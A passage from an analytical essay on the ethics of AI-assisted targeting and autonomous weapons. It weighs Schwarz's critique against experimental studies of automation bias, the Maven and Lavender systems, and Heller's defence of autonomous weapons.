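Schwarz's claim that AI narrows judgement is partly a testable prediction about behaviour. UC Merced's *Study* reports results from simulated drone strikes that support it. The researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a strike, and urged them not to kill innocent people by mistake. Participants still trusted the AI's advice too much, and carelessness does not explain this, because interviews and surveys indicated that they had taken their decisions seriously.

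An Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect. One of the researchers, Deane-Peter Baker, is among the defenders of autonomous weapons whom Renic and Schwarz criticise. The study tested 54 trainee officers and then another 27. In each of 12 short films, a person holding either a gun or a harmless object appeared near friendly soldiers, and the participant decided whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those AI software adds to video, and some of the labels were wrong.

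The labels made no significant difference, even in the second round, for which the researchers had darkened and blurred the films. The object in the person's hand mattered much more. In the clear films, the researchers' statistical model gives a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision about a person in military clothing with a rifle, but only 32 per cent if the person holds an oddly shaped camera instead. Correct labels did not measurably reduce this mistake. The result is as awkward for Schwarz as for anyone who expects such labels to make soldiers more ethical. With so few participants, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and the researchers limit their conclusion to simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

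Kahn and colleagues ran a larger experiment. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had a few seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

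In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the public. Those figures include many trials in which the advice was correct and so could not mislead anyone. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, so most people in both groups resisted bad advice. Training may explain the difference between cadets and the public, but the researchers cannot prove it, and the public had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

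Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust. This figure probably overstates distrust. It counts everyone who received correct advice and did not switch, and the number of trials suggests that it includes people whose first answer was already right. (The cadets had five easier trials each, and 44 per cent of trials came with AI advice, which makes about 519. The analysis covers 516, so it can hardly have left out the trials in which cadet and AI agreed.)

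Another finding is more relevant to Schwarz's argument. Cadets were no more likely to change their answer for an AI than for a human analyst, but they switched almost twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But they had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the assurance of testing was no guide to whether the advice was right, though the cadets could not know that. Their deference looks rather like what Kelman called authorization, where the authority came from the institution that vouched for the source, not from the machine.

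In the easier West Point trials and the clear Australian films, participants could check the advice against what they saw, whereas the UC Merced researchers were studying trust in AI under uncertainty. The designs differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the results fit the idea that AI advice sways people most when they cannot check it. An officer who approves a name on a list often cannot check the advice either. Better software may not help, because earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with systems that were consistently accurate. Distrust can also lead to deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

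### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States has used an AI targeting system, the Maven Smart System, extensively in its war against Iran. Moffett writes that Maven has helped generate more than 1,000 targets a day there. In earlier use by one Army corps, it let about 20 people match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. This is much more efficient, but it leaves far fewer people who might object or notice a mistake.

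On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 156 people, most of them children. Moffett reports that an American inquiry traced the strike to an old record that listed the school as part of a neighbouring military compound, from which it had been separated years earlier. Officials blamed outdated data, not the technology. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was probably a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The findings Moffett reports do not establish that Maven proposed the school or that its speed was why nobody caught the error.

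Moffett concludes that AI is "just a tool" and that people are responsible for how they use it, whereas Schwarz said on the Carnegie podcast that technology is "not ever just a tool". The inquiry's findings are compatible with both views. The UN mission condemned the strike using only existing law, which suggests that complying with the law can require more judgement than Schwarz's contrast between law and ethics implies. She could reply that how much checking is feasible depends on the pace commanders have chosen.

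In Gaza, the dispute is about human approval of targets. Lavender, another Israeli system, reportedly listed some 37,000 people as potential targets. Responsible Statecraft repeats an allegation by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that officers spent only a few seconds approving each one. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders would accept. If so, the decisive moral judgement came earlier, when commanders chose that level, and officers would still have been applying it if they had spent longer on each target.

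Nobody can compare these wars with the same wars fought without AI. Renic and Schwarz write that Israel had explicitly renounced a more restrictive approach to targeting, so its commanders might have accepted as many civilian deaths if analysts had picked the targets by hand. The mistake at Minab did not require AI either, since a planner could have taken the same outdated entry from a paper file. But with fewer targets to get through that day, someone might have had time to look at a recent photograph of the school.

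## Objections to Schwarz and the replies

An analyst with time to look at a recent photograph of the school in Minab might still have misread it. People constantly make such mistakes, and Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons forget this when they defend human judgement.

### Machines and human judgement

Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his emotions and reliably does what he intends. Psychologists have found that real people do not match this description, least of all in danger, and experience may not help much. When Bruce Perrin and colleagues tested air-defence officers in 1993, the experienced ones showed the same biases as the trainees.

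In this article, Heller mainly answers other critics, such as Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings. Heyns held that a person must decide afresh each time whether to use lethal force, because a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision. Heller replies that when a machine kills, the people who set its targeting rules made the decision, not the machine. They do not know exactly whom or what it will find, but armies have long fought that way. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can seek out any submarine within its range. Infantry sometimes fire at a place where the enemy may be hiding to see whether anyone moves or shoots back.

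Heller also quotes Schwarz on automation bias to show that someone supervising a weapon during combat would seldom catch its errors. She takes this as a reason to keep AI out of decisions to kill, whereas he concludes that armies have people supervising at the wrong stage. He prefers "meaningful human certification", an idea he takes from Missy Cummings. Before the battle, when they have time to think, people would choose a lawful kind of target and establish that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could.

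Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, accept that machines do not decide as people do, but object that they take over roles in which people used to exercise judgement. Similarly, a station that installs a ticket barrier may no longer have an inspector who would let a lost child through. They also deny that choosing a type of target in advance is the same as deciding to kill someone in the moment, especially when the software uses much broader criteria than a torpedo does. A soldier who fires into a wood may not know who is there, but he understands what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for it.

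Schwarz and Renic think Heller judges people much more harshly than machines. His evidence for machine vision includes a company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy and a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. They contrast this with Project Maven, the American programme behind the Maven Smart System, in which a person may have to approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Some of their technical scepticism is out of date, since they describe AI as useful mainly for narrow tasks in closed settings, which is no longer true of general-purpose AI. But results from shopping malls are still poor evidence of how well machine vision works against an enemy who is trying to fool the camera.

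In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) presents them with a dilemma. If they refuse to compare machines with soldiers at all, they must oppose autonomous weapons even where the weapons would kill fewer civilians. If they only believe that machines will always do worse, that is a prediction, and they should change their minds if it proves false. He finds signs of both positions in their reply. He also complains that they never explain why killing by a machine that does not understand death should make war more violent.

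Heller agrees that companies exaggerate and that training data are often bad. But he says soldiers' training is also flawed, and harder to fix, because no exercise can make people fear for their lives as they would in combat. He adds that the law on conduct in war mostly depends on what an attacker can see, since soldiers could hardly obey a law that required them to read minds. A uniform makes a soldier a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and he surrenders by a visible act such as raising his hands. Heller accepts that some situations do need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns, and that machines may not match soldiers in close urban fighting for decades, if ever. He says a state that wants to use a weapon would have to show that it is good enough for each setting.

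He takes the same approach to AI targeting systems. Israel's use of Lavender and Gospel worries him, but he says that if such software helped people identify lawful targets more accurately, it would enable their judgement rather than hamper it. Whether it enables or hampers judgement is an empirical question.

Heller claims that his position is falsifiable and that his critics' position is not. He is partly right, because a state can test whether a weapon outperforms soldiers at a particular task. But his forecast that autonomous weapons will one day obey the law better than people has no date, so no failure could refute it. His moral premise that consequences are what matter also can't be established by any test.

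Schwarz could answer the dilemma by saying that the comparison is incomplete, because a machine that outperforms soldiers in each attack still leaves civilians worse off if it leads an army to attack far more people. This reply would answer Heller's question about how displacing human judgement might make war more violent, but it would also commit Schwarz to the empirical claim that such machines have this effect, which could be false.

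### Technology in just war theory

Schwarz's complaint that just war theorists overlook technology is too broad if she means all of them. Steele and Heinze, in *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons*, treat technology's influence on moral agency as a central problem for the tradition. They argue that a computer that identifies targets gives its operators a "moral buffer", because they can tell themselves that the machine made the decision even though they remain responsible. Relying on the computer then comes to count as the reasonable precaution that attackers must take to spare civilians.

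Steele and Heinze's main example is doubtful. They say the crew of the USS *Vincennes* trusted a computer that had mistaken an Iranian airliner for a fighter, but Heller, like Kahn and colleagues, describes a crew that distrusted the computer. The idea of a moral buffer does not depend on this case, however, and it is close to what Schwarz says about deference to machines. Steele and Heinze also urge just war theorists to "seriously grapple" with whether trusting a computer is enough of a precaution, which suggests they thought few had done so.

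Williams (2015), in *Distant intimacy*, makes a criticism even closer to hers. He accepts for the sake of argument that drones distinguish targets better than the alternatives. He argues that just war theorists discuss distance at length but neglect the kind of space a drone network creates. An operator in Nevada can watch a man in Pakistan for days and learn his habits and whom he meets, while the man learns nothing about the operator. The country that owns the drones also decides where this space begins and ends. In 2009 the Obama administration let the CIA attack anyone it considered a potential threat within certain "boxes" near the Afghan border, and the United States could redraw the boxes at will.

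Williams thinks this is awkward for revisionists such as McMahan, who base liability on what each person has chosen to do. The drone's users target a man because of his choices but leave him no choice, since he cannot surrender to a Reaper, a large American attack drone. Part of this argument fails because drones remove a target's ability to defend himself, not his right to do so, as Williams claims. On McMahan's view, a man who is liable has no right to fight off a just attacker anyway. The argument is much stronger when analysts have picked the wrong man, who is not liable and has no chance to tell anyone who he is.

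People have surrendered to smaller drones. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, describe how Ukrainian drone pilots hunted a Russian conscript, Ruslan Anitin, through his trenches in 2023 until he came out with his hands raised and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated. After officers conferred, the pilots guided him to Ukrainian positions, where soldiers took him prisoner. The pilot who first made contact said he had felt sorry for Anitin. A Reaper's crew could feel the same pity, but in Pakistan they would have had no soldiers nearby to take a prisoner.

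Rebera and Wood answer Sparrow, who argued that pilots in no danger have little use for the traditional military virtues of courage, loyalty, honour and mercy. They think that weapons which greatly reduce risk do change soldiers' moral situation, but only by degrees. A church council condemned the crossbow in 1139, and soldiers' ideals adapted to it, as they later did to rifles and aircraft. In their view, the main change is that soldiers out of danger can think more clearly, so armies can expect better decisions from them.

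Schwarz expects technology to leave people less room for reflection, but whether it does may depend on the job. A remote pilot who can watch a house all week has more time to reflect than a soldier under fire, but an officer who must approve 80 targets an hour has very little.

These writers show that people who study the ethics of war do examine how technology affects soldiers' judgement. Schwarz's narrower claim, that theorists overlook this influence when they assess who is liable to harm, holds up better. Steele and Heinze, like Rebera and Wood, are mainly concerned with the people who attack. Williams considers the people they target, and he finds much the same gap in McMahan's and Strawser's work as Schwarz does.

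### A weapon's influence as one more effect

A defender of the tool view could also treat a weapon's influence on judgement as one of its effects. The existing principles already require people to take bad effects into account, and these would include making commanders careless or governments too ready to fight.

Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they would make it easier for democracies to go to war. Voters dislike both losing their own soldiers and killing foreign civilians. In experiments in two Western countries, Robert Johns and Graeme Davies found that support for military action fell as civilian deaths rose, even when the civilians belonged to a different religion or the action was more likely to succeed. A weapon that spared soldiers and civilians would therefore weaken both restraints on war.

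Heller still opposes a ban on these grounds because it would keep soldiers in danger to discourage their governments from fighting, even when a country like Ukraine is defending itself. To be consistent, supporters of the ban would also have to give up most of the more precise weapons of the past century. He concludes that there is a tragic conflict between making war more humane and ending it. His argument uses familiar principles and evidence about voters, without any theory of how technology shapes moral thought.

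The political scientist Benjamin Banta gives a historical reason to think that old principles can cope with new weapons. In *“The Sort of War They Deserve”?* (2018), he compares the debate about military robots with the debate about bombers between the world wars. Many opponents of air power assumed that bombers would inevitably destroy cities, and concluded that only abolishing war would help. The Italian strategist Giulio Douhet shared the assumption but concluded that air forces should bomb civilians, because he thought terror would end wars sooner and so save lives. Meanwhile, experts from six countries drafted the Hague Rules of 1923, which would have allowed attacks on munitions factories and prohibited indiscriminate bombing of civilians, but states never came close to ratifying them.

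Both the pacifists and Douhet were wrong about what the technology made inevitable. The Second World War did not begin with widespread terror bombing, and in 1977 states agreed to a treaty that restricted air attacks. Walzer helped clarify the principle by arguing that workers who make what soldiers need to fight may be targets, but workers who make what soldiers need to live, such as food, may not. Banta finds early versions of these ideas in the Hague Rules, so people could have used them before the bombing started.

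Banta's history suggests an objection to Schwarz, though he is not writing about her. He draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's warning that impossibly strict principles can backfire, because people who think all war is wicked see no reason to observe limits within it. Schwarz wants just war thinking to restrict harm to civilians as far as possible. If soldiers decide that no attack could meet her standard, they may disregard it.

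Other parts of the same history support her. J. M. Spaight, a former British air ministry official, predicted in 1925 that bombers would attack industrial and military targets because destroying homes would gain them nothing. Bombers turned out to be less precise than he had hoped, but in 1944 he still defended the bombing of populated centres as part of the same strategy. Banta also cites the philosopher Henry Shue, who notes that more recently, as American weapons became more precise, the US military became more permissive about what counts as a military objective.

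Schwarz could use these examples to reply that a weapon's influence on judgement differs from its other effects. An officer who knows that a program overstates its confidence by ten percentage points can subtract ten. But if the weapon has changed what the officer regards as a military objective, the officer can't make a similar correction, because the standard they would use to make it has itself changed.

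Other people can still notice that it has moved. Banta criticises the change using the ordinary distinction between combatants and civilians, and he wants theorists to ask whether a new weapon is "altering how we conceive of ends". He faults Strawser for assuming that a war is just before assessing the drone, which keeps Strawser from asking whether the drone's safety helps to cause unjust strikes. Banta therefore makes a large part of Schwarz's point while working within just war theory. His success also supports her complaint about method, since he had to question assumptions that Strawser takes as given.

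### Relational ethics and the commander's choice

Archambault admires *Death Machines* but finds that it offers "few specifics" about weapons. Schwarz moves between remotely piloted drones, partly automated systems and fully autonomous weapons, and says little about how armies use them. He thinks she does this on principle, because in her view working out a separate ethics for each weapon would mean accepting the biopolitics she criticises.

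Even so, the differences between weapons matter to Schwarz's own argument. The pilots hunting Anitin could change their minds, while an autonomous weapon could spare him only if its designers had enabled it to recognise surrender. She is more careful about these differences in her later work. Schwarz and Renic's reply to Heller depends partly on a technical distinction between an old homing torpedo and a weapon that uses AI to identify its targets.

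One can make a similar complaint about her advice to commanders. In the invented case of the suspected bomb-maker, a commander who applies the principles of necessity and proportionality at least knows what to compare. A commander who follows relational ethics would consider what they could say to the families of the dead, but would also owe an answer to the people in the market, whom the bomb may kill. If one commander fired and another waited, we could not use relational ethics to decide which of them was wrong.

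Schwarz could reply that the older principles are often no more decisive. Steele and Heinze point out that nobody has a precise way to weigh destroying an enemy radar against killing civilians, so two conscientious commanders can also disagree about proportionality. Rebera and Wood similarly argue that a soldier can rely on either a rule or good character in easy cases, but that in hard cases any rule may need so much interpretation that it only seems to give clearer guidance than character does.

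Rules are still useful to people who judge the commander afterwards. An investigator can find out whether the commander checked the house for children and chose the smaller missile, but can hardly tell whether he or she struggled over the decision. Schwarz can accept that armies would therefore still need their rules as well as relational ethics.

Schwarz's approach gives clearer guidance when the law permits soldiers to kill but does not require it. During the Iraq War, the Mahdi militia used a child to observe American forces and help target them. Steele and Heinze report that the Americans could lawfully have shot the child but refused to on moral grounds. Relational ethics explains this refusal well, because the soldiers responded to the child as a child and not just as a lawful target. Heller warns that sparing lawful targets can do more harm than good. The child's reports might have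 led to other deaths, and the soldiers would have had to answer for those too.

A commander who accepted Schwarz's view could act on it well before anyone finds a target. They could limit the targets approved each day to the number their staff can properly examine, and insist that the software list waiting and arrest among the options. These instructions are as specific as many military rules. Heller could support them, since he also wants people to make the important judgements before a battle, while they have time to think. He would then ask whether the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do, and Schwarz would also ask why the army wants to attack so many people.
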